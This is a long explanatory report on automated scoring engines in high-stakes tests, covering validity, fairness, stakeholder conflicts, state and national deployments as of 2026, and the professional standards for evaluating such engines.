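# Automated scoring in high-stakes tests: who has a stake, what evidence is required, and how researchers and test developers can work together

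## What automated scoring is and where it decides things

Automated scoring is the use of a computer program to score answers that people write or speak in a test. Test developers call these answers constructed responses, to distinguish them from options picked from a list, and they call the program a scoring engine. Some engines rate the quality of the writing or speech. Others rate knowledge, for example by checking whether a short answer in a biology test contains the right ideas. Both kinds of score can be used in admission decisions, visa files, schools' public ratings and graduation records.

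Two professions work on these engines, and they mostly publish in different places. Psychometricians study the statistics of tests, while researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, build much of the software. In *Automated Scoring*, Madnani and Cahill (2018), NLP researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, addressed others in their field. They wrote that public datasets and competitions had spread the impression that automated scoring is a fairly simple machine-learning task, in which the best engine most closely reproduces the human scores. They argued that an engine in a real test must do more than agree with human scores, because test takers, institutions, teachers, question writers and business managers each need something else from it.

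### From the question to the reported score

STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, includes an essay question in its reading and English tests from grade 3 upwards. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how these questions are developed and the essays scored. Content experts write a reading passage and a question, committees of teachers and administrators review both, and the agency tries the question out on students without counting it towards their results. Each question has a rubric that defines what a response must show to earn each score, with up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions. Educators then meet to score a sample of the trial essays together. Essays that clearly exemplify a score become anchor responses, with notes on why each earned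 its score. In practice, these anchor responses set the boundary between one score and the next, such as a 2 and a 3.

Raters study anchor essays, practise on others, and must pass a qualification set before scoring real ones. Two scorers then rate each essay, for a combined maximum of 10 points, according to the Texas Education Agency's *2026 STAAR English I Scoring Guide* (2026). If two human scorers give an essay 4 and 3, the student gets 7 points. The agency adds the points from the rest of the test, converts the total to a scale score, and reports that score with a performance level. In New Jersey, panels of educators go through the questions from easiest to hardest and recommend the cut scores where each level begins, as Schiff and Boczany explained in *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting* (2026).

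Before a live test, developers train a scoring engine on trial essays that human raters have scored, then check it on scored essays they kept out of the training. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas collected 3,000 responses for this purpose and had people score them in two rounds. During the live test, the engine replaces the first rater. In Texas it scores every English-language answer, and human raters rescore at least a quarter of them. In 2023, people still scored all of the state's Spanish-language tests.

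This kind of engine depends on earlier human work, which can limit when it can be used. In 2024, New Hampshire went back to human scoring because its contractor had not yet trained the engine on a batch of new writing prompts developed with the state's teachers (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

### Three kinds of engine

The idea goes back to 1966, when Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued that computers would soon be able to grade essays. His program measured features that computers of the time could count, such as essay length, and he combined the counts using the formula that best predicted human grades.

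Feature-based engines still work on Page's principle, with much better measurements. In Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), Susan Lottridge, Chris Ormerod and Amir Jafari describe the usual pipeline, in which the program cleans up the text, measures a set of chosen properties, called features, and feeds the numbers into a statistical model that predicts the score. In the simplest case the model is a weighted sum, score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …, where each f is a feature such as the rate of grammatical errors and the weights b come from fitting the formula to human scores. The Texas agency's list of features, which The Gatesville Messenger printed in *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams*, includes syntax, spelling, text complexity, paragraphing and features tied to the meaning of the response. Developers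 need scored responses and a good deal of expert work on the features. Madnani, Cahill and Anastassia Loukina note in another chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book that developers may be able to reuse a model of writing quality for a new question, whereas a model of content knowledge may need new training for each one. A developer who uses a weighted sum can explain a score by listing every feature and its weight and identifying the ones that lowered it. This explanation is exact about the arithmetic but less exact about the writing, since the features only approximate what a human rater considers.

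Neural engines learn from the text of essays instead of relying on a hand-made list of features. Researchers first applied them to essays around 2016, and newer ones start from a language model such as BERT, published in 2018. BERT's makers trained it on a very large body of ordinary text by hiding words and having the model predict them. The program splits the essay into words or fragments of words ("decompose" becomes "de", "com" and "pose"), turns each fragment into a list of numbers that reflects the contexts where it tends to occur, and passes these lists through many layers of calculation that relate the fragments to one another. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the missing word, with one that outputs a score, and then train the whole network on human-scored essays. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari, in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier, compared engines on two school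 writing questions, with scores from 1 to 4 for organisation. With 1,500 training essays, the BERT engine agreed with human raters about as well as a feature-based engine did. With more essays it gradually moved ahead, while the feature-based engine did not improve. Developers can measure how accurate and consistent a neural engine's scores are, but the network stores what it has learned in millions of unnamed parameters, so they cannot simply read off why an essay earned a 2.

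A generative engine is a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Its operator supplies the question, the rubric, the essay and written instructions, perhaps with a few scored examples, and the model generates a score. It does not need thousands of scored essays for training, though developers still need scored essays to check how well it scores. On request, it will also generate an explanation that a student can follow, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the score. Officials in Texas, Massachusetts and New Jersey all describe engines that developers train on human scores. A New Jersey spokesman said the state's contractor does not use generative AI, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

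### How testers judge a score

A test's construct is the knowledge or skill its developers set out to measure, and it is often narrower than the test's name suggests. Students taking New Jersey's writing test write one essay in one sitting. The New Jersey Department of Education's *Writing Rubrics for the NJSLA-A and the NJGPA-A* therefore warns that the responses are first drafts and give no evidence of how a student handles the full writing process. The construct is on-demand writing, so a scoring engine for that test has to measure that too.

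Reliability is consistency. An essay that earns a 3 today should also earn a 3 next month or from another qualified rater. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the scores. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) illustrate the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will agree on the scores, so the test is reliable, but it gives little insight into a pupil's writing because spelling is only a small part of writing. Psychometricians call this problem construct underrepresentation. The opposite problem is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Essay length is the standard example. Longer essays tend to get higher scores, but length is not part of writing proficiency, and Madnani and Cahill argue that developers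 should not use it as a feature in a scoring engine, however well it predicts the human score.

Validity also depends on how a score is used. A writing score may be decent evidence of what a pupil can do but very poor evidence of how well the pupil's teacher teaches.

Fairness here means that a score has the same meaning whichever group the test taker belongs to. Suppose trained raters judge two sets of essays equally good, one by native English speakers and one by students still learning English, but the engine regularly scores the learners' essays half a point lower. The engine is then unfair to the learners, even if its average error over all students is tiny.

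A test has high stakes when its result has serious consequences for someone. New Jersey's eleventh-graders take a graduation test scored from 300 to 650, with a pass mark of 450. In 2026, 75.1 per cent passed in English, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJGPA-A Standard Setting Summary and Cut Scores* (2026). To graduate, the others must retake the test, reach the required score on an approved alternative, or submit a portfolio of work.

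### Where engines are at work in late 2026

Texas has used its scoring engine since December 2023 on essays, as well as on short answers in science and social studies. Human raters were still reviewing at least a quarter of the scores when The Texas Tribune reported on the tests in September 2026. Test scores there affect more than the student, because they count toward the A to F ratings that the state gives schools and districts.

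Massachusetts has been expanding its use of automated scoring. In 2024 the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education used it only for English essays and had people score every other written answer. From spring 2027 its tests for grades 3 to 8 will include a new type of question that calls for one or two paragraphs, and the department will use a combination of automated and human scoring for those answers, as it does for the essays. People first score thousands of responses to train and test the scoring engine. They then score any response the engine cannot and check a percentage of the rest, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, updated in November 2026.

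The share of writing scored by machine is harder to establish in New Jersey. Around 2016, the state began to have one person and one engine score each piece of writing, with a second person called in if the two scores were far apart, a former director of assessments told Government Technology. The state later relied more on the engine, and by 2025 an engine alone was scoring about 90 per cent of student essays, according to the department's spokesman. For the new adaptive tests of spring 2026, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, assumed in its proposal that people would score 25 per cent of responses. The actual share seems to have been different. In July, Schiff and Boczany, who run the state's testing, attributed the late results partly to "extensive hand scoring" of the writing and partly to the work of setting new cut scores. The proposal is therefore not reliable evidence of how the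 tests were scored. The department has also added a review by an additional person for any student who scores within two scale points of the pass mark and got the lowest possible score on both writing rubrics, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

Yaneva and von Davier observe in their preface that the field of automated scoring has concentrated on language proficiency because software is most accurate at scoring spelling, grammar and coherence, which are what language tests measure. In the 2010s, ETS used its engine, e-rater, alongside human raters to score essays for TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

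National school examinations have been slower to adopt automated scoring, and practice differs between countries. England's regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, has used an engine since 2025 to help mark a writing test that counts towards the literacy requirement of the national school qualification (*AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*). *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) examined the first round of 2026, when the engine did the live marking. Human markers, who did not see the engine's scores, marked 32,406 answers again. NZQA had chosen these largely because they were difficult, either because the engine's confidence rating was low or because the result was near the pass mark.

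Testing bodies say they use automated scoring for its speed, lower cost and consistency. An engine returns scores sooner and more cheaply than human raters, according to Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020) in *Digital Module 18*, and it applies the same procedure to every essay, within a year and across years. In Texas, the cost argument arose from a test redesign that increased the number of open-ended questions six- or sevenfold. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, according to The Texas Tribune. In New Zealand, the main argument is speed. More than 55,000 students sat the writing test in May 2025, and NZQA returned their results three and a half weeks earlier than the year before, which gave those who had failed more time to prepare for the next attempt, according to *Embracing AI in student assessments* by NZQA's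 chief executive, Klinkum (2025).

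## Who has a stake in the scores, and where their demands conflict

Madnani and Cahill wrote their 2018 paper to persuade other NLP researchers to change how they work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Public datasets and competitions have made automated scoring look like a self-contained prediction task, which researchers win by matching the human scores most closely.
2. An engine in a real test affects five groups of people. Their aims are all legitimate, but they differ and sometimes collide.
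3. Choices that researchers make early, such as which features to compute and which kind of model to train, limit how far anyone can meet those aims later.
4. Researchers must therefore take the other groups' aims into account from the start of their research.

Madnani and Cahill never explicitly state the third premise. They come closest when they deny that these problems arise only once a company turns research into a product. But their argument depends on it, because if a company could add fairness and clear explanations to a finished engine, researchers could keep competing over accuracy and leave the rest to others.

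This is a position paper, and its account of what people want comes from two researchers at a testing company, with no survey or interviews to support it.

### What the five groups want

Score users include test takers and institutions. Test takers want a scoring engine to accurately measure the same skills as a well-trained human rater. They also want their results quickly, with some explanation of their score and what to work on before a retake. Universities, immigration authorities and school districts use the scores to make decisions, so they want the scores to be valid, reliable and free of bias against any group of test takers.

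Teachers don't want anyone to use the scores for a purpose the test was not built for, such as judging their teaching. If the engine also gives feedback in class, they want that feedback to be reasonably accurate and to keep students working on the material.

Subject-matter experts write the questions, choose a set that covers the whole construct, and write the rubric. They want the engine to follow that rubric and to ignore anything outside the construct. Business units, which may bid for state contracts to develop and score school tests, want an engine that is fast and cheap to run and doesn't measurably reduce the test's validity or reliability.

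NLP researchers want automated scores to agree closely with human scores. They also want to use the newest methods, publish what they learn, and build programs from separate parts so they can, for example, replace an old grammar parser with a better one.

### Four conflicts

Researchers and business units disagree about time and money. A business unit may want to launch early on a small budget. Researchers may want to pay people to score more responses, or spend months adapting a published technique, because an engine trained on too little material may fail on new answers. New Hampshire faced this problem in 2024, when it had new writing prompts but no engine trained on them.

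The most accurate model may be the hardest to explain to score users. Researchers who care mainly about agreement tend to choose complex models, while test takers want to know what lowered their scores. Institutions want evidence that the engine is not biased, a subject that Madnani and Cahill found little discussed in NLP research. They blamed this partly on public datasets that lack demographic information about the writers. Researchers with only those data cannot check whether the engine treats groups alike.

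Subject-matter experts fear that an engine will undo their work by using information outside the construct or by measuring only part of it. Researchers find this hard to prevent because rubrics are complicated and partly subjective. Texas, for example, awards points for the development of ideas. A program can count linking words much more easily than it can compute whether one idea develops another. Researchers can ask human raters how they apply the rubric, but raters cannot fully explain their own judgements.

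Researchers and teachers disagree mostly about classroom tools. Researchers want to try these tools in real lessons, where they can collect essays and signs of student engagement. Teachers do not want to lose lesson time to a crude program that distracts the class, and they need time to come to trust the researchers.

### Dropping a feature that adds little accuracy

Madnani and Cahill illustrate their position with the seemingly harmless decision to drop features from an engine. Researchers often run an ablation study, in which they remove features and measure how much worse the engine predicts human scores. Dropping features that take a lot of computing and barely improve accuracy makes the program simpler. But if those features measured an important part of the construct, the engine no longer measures something that human raters must judge under the rubric.

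It may seem odd that an important feature could add so little. Some invented numbers show how this happens. An engine has one feature for language conventions and one for organisation, both measured in standard deviations from the average student. The conventions feature correlates 0.70 with human scores and the organisation feature 0.65. They also correlate 0.80 with each other, because students who write correct sentences usually organise their essays well too. The best weighted sum is then

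score = 0.50 × conventions + 0.25 × organisation,

and it correlates 0.72 with human scores. With conventions alone, the best formula is score = 0.70 × conventions, and the correlation is 0.70. The researchers have lost only 0.02, but some students' scores change much more:

| Student | Score from both features | Score from conventions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average conventions, organisation one standard deviation above average | 0.25 | 0.00 |
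| Conventions one standard deviation below average, average organisation | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Conventions one standard deviation above average, average organisation | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The researchers gain a simpler program, and the business unit gets cheaper scoring. Students who write correctly but organise less well also gain. Students whose organisation is better than their grammar lose, and they may include many who are still learning English. The subject-matter experts lose because part of their rubric no longer has its own effect on the score. Any institution that takes the score as evidence of organisation loses too. Even the business unit's gain may not last, because it needs a valid test to sell.

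The damage can also grow if tutors learn that organisation has no separate effect on the score, because they then have less reason to teach it. Organisation and conventions may become less correlated as a result, and the engine's accuracy will then fall in a way that no one could have predicted from the original ablation study.

Researchers can still delete some features. A feature called "organisation" that only counts linking words may measure organisation so badly that removing it would not reduce how well the scores cover the construct. An accuracy figure cannot show whether this is the case, so researchers need to ask the subject-matter experts before they delete any feature.

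### Who is missing, and who decides

Human raters have an obvious stake, but they are not one of the five groups in the 2018 paper, which treats them as a source of scores and as people whom researchers might question about the rubric. According to Ofqual, examiners fulfilled about 73,000 marking contracts in 2025 for the four exam boards that issued England's GCSE and A-level results. Texas expected its scoring engine to cut the number of temporary scorers by about two thirds. Labour unions are not among the five groups either, though *Validity of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, 2024; first published in 2003) noted that they had long watched automation with concern.

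Parents, employers and the general public are also absent. Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026) surveys all three, along with students, teachers, head teachers and universities. Regulators are different because they can forbid a use of a scoring engine even if all five groups would accept it.

The paper's grouping of test takers with institutions is another weakness. An applicant just below a university's required score wants the benefit of the doubt, while the university wants to avoid admitting people who cannot follow its courses. An engine that scores too high helps the applicant but makes the university more likely to admit such people.

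Madnani and Cahill compare pleasing everyone to a difficult constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solution must meet every condition at once. An engine that is easier to explain may cost more to build. More open-ended questions may measure a skill better but require an engine that takes longer to develop and is harder to understand. Sometimes no solution meets every condition, and somebody must decide which one to relax. The advice to incorporate everyone's perspective leaves open who should decide. Madnani and Cahill say they do not want to be prescriptive, and they accept that business considerations will sometimes limit what researchers can do.

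Their position would be more useful if it ranked these demands. Validity and freedom from bias could be minimum requirements, with cost, speed and technical novelty considered only among engines that meet them. The professional standards they cite tend to support this ranking. Under the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, for instance, test developers should document the accuracy of computer scoring and correct any systematic source of error. Without such a rule, whoever controls the budget will tend to make the decision, and that is rarely the test takers.

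### What writing educators object to

Many writing teachers have a more basic objection, about what the scores should measure. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) reviews two decades of this debate and quotes Les Perelman, a prominent critic of essay-scoring engines, who regards writing as an act of conveying information, feelings or opinions to another person. On this view, the success of a piece of writing depends on its audience and purpose, so a program that measures properties of the text misses what matters most.

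A more practical complaint is that good writing comes to mean whatever an engine measures. Researchers at ETS acknowledged in 2013 that scoring engines did not explicitly evaluate whether an essay's reasoning was valid, its evidence strong or its facts correct. Students can also raise their scores without developing their ideas, by adding "however" and long words or by never starting a sentence with "and".

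These criticisms apply best to feature-based engines. A generative engine can at least be instructed to judge the reasoning and evidence, so researchers should test whether its scores reflect them.

Aull also doubts that human raters are a safe standard. She cites research showing that raters typically undervalue answers in non-standard English, even when the content is equivalent to that of an answer in standard English. An engine trained on their scores can learn to do the same. She also suggests that raters who are trained to agree with an engine may start to judge writing the way the engine scores it.

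Williamson, a writing scholar himself, thought his colleagues had weakened their case by ignoring the evidence that engine developers presented. In his view, writing teachers were asking whether a computer could read, while measurement specialists were asking whether it could reproduce raters' scores. Studies of holistic scoring, in which a rater gives an essay one overall mark, had found that raters also read in a limited way. They decided quickly, and those who agreed most with one another read in the most focused way. Even if an engine matched the raters perfectly, the writing teachers' objection would therefore remain, because it applies to the human procedure as well.

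Williamson judged validity by whether the score led to a good decision. He pointed to a programme at the University of Pittsburgh that placed new students in writing courses. Teachers read each student's essay and decided whether the student belonged in their own course or in the one above or below. The programme's director judged the procedure by how accurately it placed students, and revised it after each study. It also cost less. At the time, nobody had compared this approach with ETS's e-rater, so Williamson could not say which made better placements.

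Researchers cannot resolve this dispute by building an engine that measures the test's construct more faithfully. If that construct is the ability to write a first draft alone in one sitting, the people who chose it have to defend that choice.

### The case for competitions

Madnani and Cahill acknowledge that public datasets have led to useful technical advances. A stronger argument for these datasets is that readers can tell whether a new method is an improvement when everyone uses the same essays and the same measure. The best-known essays come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition. Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, tested a neural engine on them and got an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.761, against about 0.705 for a feature-based engine. QWK measures agreement between two sets of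 scores. It equals 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, recount Elijah Mayfield and Alan Black's 2020 finding that engines based on BERT did about as well as older ones but needed far more computing. A business unit can use that finding directly, even though it comes from a narrow comparison of accuracy.

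Critics can also check published comparisons. Perelman re-examined a well-known study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner, which many people took as proof that engines were as accurate as human raters. His main objections, as Aull summarises them, were that the study compared very different writing tasks in the same way, never defined the construct, and treated rounding and disagreements between raters in ways that favoured the engines. On one set of scores for ideas, organisation and style, human raters agreed exactly 76 per cent of the time, against 55 to 70 per cent for the engines. Perelman concluded that the data gave some, but not conclusive, support to the view that people scored more reliably.

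He criticizes how the study handled the scores and what it left undefined. Madnani and Cahill's complaint about missing demographic data is similar. A competition could provide that data and define its construct clearly while still choosing a winner.

### What generative engines change

General-purpose language models fit poorly with the argument's third premise. Their makers were not designing an engine for a particular test, yet the models can use a rubric directly, which subject-matter experts had wanted for years. Research that ignores test takers and rubrics can evidently still produce a tool that is useful for both. The premise is more plausible for people who choose, adapt and check an engine for a real test.

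Generative engines ease the conflict with business units by removing most of the cost of training data. Tian and colleagues observe that individual teachers can now set up automated scoring that once required an institution. But a company can now launch an engine without involving a researcher who would ask for more time. The company still needs human scores to check whether the engine works, and it may be tempted not to collect them.

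The conflict with subject-matter experts has changed. Experts can now give a model their rubric directly, without waiting for researchers to turn it into features, but they cannot be sure that the model follows it. Tian and colleagues gave four 2025 models the official rubrics and sample answers for 822 responses from Massachusetts state tests. For written expression and conventions, QWK ranged from 0.39 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models also tended to inflate scores and had trouble giving zeros, despite instructions meant to prevent leniency.

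Newer models show a related weakness. A Cambridge-led team tested three leading systems, in their latest versions as of April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems matched the examiners' broad grade bands between 35 and 65 per cent of the time, and often marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high (University of Cambridge, 2026). They also gave extra credit for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which the university says are often unrelated to academic standards. Madnani and Cahill told developers to leave out essay length, but a generative engine has no feature list to delete it from.

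Choosing a smaller, cheaper model is the modern counterpart to dropping an expensive feature. In the Massachusetts comparison, GPT-5 Mini had a QWK of 0.87 in mathematics, compared with 0.95 for GPT-5. The gap was much wider in reading comprehension and analysis, where GPT-5 Mini had 0.56 and GPT-5 had 0.79. A company that looked only at mathematics would miss most of the loss. These comparisons are approximate, since each model failed to return usable scores for some responses. Smaller models are not always worse, since Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4 on written expression.

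The conflict with test takers over explanations remains, because they cannot rely on the ones a model generates.

### Do teachers accept machine scores for grades that count?

Direct evidence about national examinations is old. In a YouGov poll for Ofqual, only 26 per cent of respondents would have been happy for AI to mark GCSEs and A levels (Tes, 2020, *1 in 4 people support use of AI in GCSE marking*). Six in ten teachers and 58 per cent of head teachers said they would not be happy with it, though four in ten heads supported using AI to check the accuracy of marking. In a later poll of 1,012 British teachers, two thirds still considered AI too unreliable to assess pupils' work (Busby, 2024, *Two in three teachers say AI is ‘too unreliable’*).

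In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62 per cent of 545 American teachers had used AI for their work. Of those, 69 per cent had used it to create quizzes and other materials, but only 15 per cent for grading or written feedback, which is about one in eleven of all the teachers. The figure is higher in England. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that, late in 2025, 46 per cent of teachers who used AI for schoolwork had used it for marking, but describes this use as limited in depth. Among teachers who had never used AI, 56 per cent worried about reliability and 35 per cent thought that checking the output would cancel out any time saved. Neither survey measured how many teachers let a machine's score stand as a final grade.

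*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers who tried a generative grading tool in 33 classrooms during a seven-week pilot in Washington state. The teachers often liked the tool's comments but distrusted its scores. One reported that it marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a 10-point assignment, and another that it took off points for things outside the rubric. Many treated the output as a first draft and made the final decision themselves. The teachers were volunteers, probably more open to AI than most, and some of the researchers worked for a company involved in the project. The 2026 paper on Massachusetts tests also reports that teachers distrust AI scores, but it relies on these same 19 teachers.

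Teachers' preference for human scoring is weaker when they do not know where a score came from. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers compared anonymous scores for ten samples of students' design work. More of them preferred the teaching assistant's score for six samples and the AI's score for four. The Research Schools Network describes an English school trust that recommends leaving 90 per cent of the marking to AI, and two of its teachers chose 100 per cent and were satisfied. This is one trust's account of a tool it had adopted, so it is weak evidence about teachers in general.

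Teachers care about more than accuracy. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Six would let AI draft or do much of their quiz marking, three would use it only for ideas or checking, three refused, and one gave no clear position. Those who accepted AI marking and explained their conditions wanted the model to have a rubric or marking criteria. All three who refused worked in government schools, and their quizzes had answer keys, so they could easily have checked the results. They refused because they regarded marking as their own work and expected students to look for signs of a teacher's effort.

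Some students seem to want a person involved in grading. One teacher in the Washington pilot asked a class whether AI could grade all their work, and every student said no, because they wanted her to read it and notice their jokes. In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), 60 per cent of students thought their teaching assistants' feedback was fairer, even though the AI had given them higher grades. Students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) accepted an automated grader for practice, but several wanted a person to confirm any grade that counted. Staff on their course already checked automated exam scores, which may have shaped what the students expected.

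## Deciding whether machine scoring suits the purpose of the test

Proposals to add a scoring engine to an existing test usually come from a business unit that wants to cut costs, or from researchers who believe their software can score a certain kind of answer. Madnani and Cahill want subject-matter experts to join the discussion early in both cases. The experts know the construct and the rubric, and they have the guidelines and training materials that human raters use. Researchers who have only a batch of scored answers must guess what the test measures. If they guess wrong, they may build an engine that measures only part of the skill or mishandles unusual answers.

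The group should write a validity argument before anyone programs a scoring engine. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes how to do this. Developers list every claim that people must accept to get from a test taker's answer to a decision about that person, then judge whether the evidence makes each claim plausible. The argument applies to a proposed interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself. An engine can therefore be good enough for practice essays but not for admission, even if it would give an essay the same score in both settings.

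### Four claims about one essay

Suppose a university applicant takes an English test and has 30 minutes to discuss whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. The rubric covers argument, organisation and language, on a scale from 1 to 6. She gets a 4, which is exactly what the university requires. When the university admits her, it relies on four claims:

1. Scoring: the 4 reflects how well her essay meets the rubric.
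2. Generalisation: she would have scored about 4 on any other question the test might have set.
3. Extrapolation: people who write such essays at level 4 can cope with the writing in a degree course.
4. Decision: admitting applicants with a 4 or more, and rejecting the rest, is a sound use of the score.

A university that uses human raters relies on the same claims, but an engine can break them in new ways.

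If none of the scoring engine's features captures argument, an applicant's essay may get a 4 for its long words and correct grammar. An equally fluent essay that never takes a position would also get a 4. To support the claim that the engine scores answers correctly, experts need to review answers at every score level and judge whether the rubric justifies each score.

The university does not care which question the applicant answered, so her score should also indicate how well she would have answered others. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes between generalising from the tasks in one test to all the tasks the syllabus allows and the larger step of generalising to the skill as a whole. An engine trained on essays about cars may have learned which words good essays about cars contain.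 *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which QWK was 0.225 lower when researchers did not train the engine for the particular question.

An engine's errors also tend to repeat. Many tests set a second essay to reduce the effect of an error on either one. If two human raters, one per essay, misjudge the applicant independently, each typically by half a point, the error in her average is typically about 0.35 points (0.5 ÷ √2). But an engine that underrates her style by half a point will probably do so on both essays, leaving her average half a point too low. Her two scores will also be close together, so a developer who checks only consistency will think the test is very reliable.

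An engine's scores can closely match human raters' scores and still fail to support the extrapolation claim, which is that scores reflect performance beyond the test. For example, human scores might predict success at university mainly because raters reward good arguments. An engine might reproduce most of those scores from grammar and vocabulary without measuring the quality of the argument, and so predict success less well. Coaching aimed at grammar and vocabulary could weaken the prediction further. Developers can investigate by comparing how well human and engine scores each correlate with the same outside measure, such as applicants' reading scores or first-year marks.

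Errors near the required score matter most to the decision. Suppose an engine pulls scores towards the middle, so that a 3 from human raters tends to become a 4 and a 6 tends to become a 5. A university that requires a 4 will admit some applicants whom the raters would have kept out, but applicants whose 6 becomes a 5 will still get in. A scholarship committee that requires a 6 will turn down some applicants whom the raters would have passed. Developers should therefore count how many decisions would change if the engine replaced the raters, and in which direction.

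Developers should write the argument before building the engine, because each claim calls for data they may not be able to get later, such as applicants' first languages, a second human score or university marks. They should also write down in advance which results would make them abandon the plan. Staff will find it easier to explain away a disappointing result once their company has paid for an engine.

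### What the 2014 Standards require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are professional guidance, not law. Three American organisations publish them jointly: NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education), APA (the American Psychological Association) and AERA (the American Educational Research Association). Madnani and Cahill picked out four standards relevant to automated scoring.

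Standard 3.8 covers any test with constructed responses, whether people or machines score them. Developers should collect and report evidence that the scores support the intended interpretation for each relevant group of test takers. In the admission example, they would have to check whether a score of 4 means the same for Mandarin speakers as for Spanish speakers, since an average over all applicants would not show this.

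Under Standard 4.19, developers who use algorithms to score answers should document what answers at each score level are like and give both the theoretical and the empirical basis for using the algorithm. A close match with human scores provides only the empirical basis. For the theoretical basis, developers must explain why the engine's calculations should reflect argument and organisation.

Under Standard 6.8, those responsible for scoring should set out their procedures and, if a computer scores complex answers, document the accuracy of the algorithm and the process. Under Standard 6.9, they should also monitor the quality of scoring and document and correct any systematic source of error, so their duties continue after the engine goes live.

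None of these four standards sets a minimum accuracy. They also don't resolve the conflict between keeping commercial algorithms proprietary and letting test users evaluate them, which NCME's *Testing Standards* illustrates with essay scoring. In 2014 this was mainly a problem for universities that relied on testing companies. Now a testing company that rents a large language model has the same problem with its own supplier.

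The 2014 edition of the Standards is still current, and developers have to work from its wording until the three organisations publish the revision now under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people in charge of the revision. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents had asked for the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation. NCME's programme for its April 2026 conference, *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026), lists three sessions on the revision, including one on the chapters about test operations, which cover scoring. But in September 2026 NCME's website still presented the 2014 edition, and in October APA's public-comment portal listed no draft, although one may have circulated elsewhere.

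Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*, found no single set of standards for people who build scoring engines, so they compiled ten from 16 earlier documents. The first is about how closely an engine's scores match human scores. The second is that developers should describe the engine openly enough for others to judge whether it covers the construct.

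### Five areas of evidence

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) has been especially influential among those 16 documents. It names five areas in which developers need evidence. All three authors worked at ETS, and David Williamson is not the writing scholar named Williamson who wrote about placement at Pittsburgh.

Developers first consider whether the engine's capabilities fit the purpose of the test. Wilkens and colleagues explain that developers check the engine against the construct, the task design, the rubric and the kind of score they intend to report. An engine that detects grammatical errors well might suit a separate language score, but it would not suit a single score that a university also treats as evidence of how well a test taker can argue.

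Developers next check how well the engine agrees with human scores, but they must first check the quality of the human scores. If two trained raters often disagree, an engine is unlikely to agree well with either. Developers then compare the engine's agreement with a rater to the agreement between two raters, and check whether the engine's average score is higher or lower than the human average. Williamson and colleagues suggest numerical limits for these comparisons. They also recommend checking the reported score as well as the score on each question, because small errors on several questions may cancel out or add up.

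Even perfect agreement with a human rater would not be enough to show that machine scoring suits the purpose of the test. Wood and colleagues quote a 2002 review warning that an engine that matches one rater completely may have copied that rater's personal biases as well as their skill.

Developers compare engine scores with independent measures, which can be other sections of the test or measures from outside it. Engine scores should relate to these measures in about the same way as human scores do. Developers would use this comparison to test the extrapolation claim about the applicant. Evidence of generalisation comes from new questions, other kinds of task and other groups of test takers. For consequences, developers examine how the engine changes decisions, including for particular groups, and what score users must know to interpret the results properly.

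Wilkens and colleagues tried to turn these areas into measurements for the written part of a French certification test, the *Test de connaissance du français*. They compared eight kinds of engine on about 27,000 exam essays, each rated by two people. To check generalisation, they used another 961 essays, each rated by at least nine people. They had to leave out independent measures because they could not get the test takers' other scores. To examine the construct, they correlated the essays' linguistic properties with their levels, because marking every relevant property by hand would have taken too much work. Such correlations show that better essays differ in certain ways, but not that an engine gives them higher scores for those reasons.

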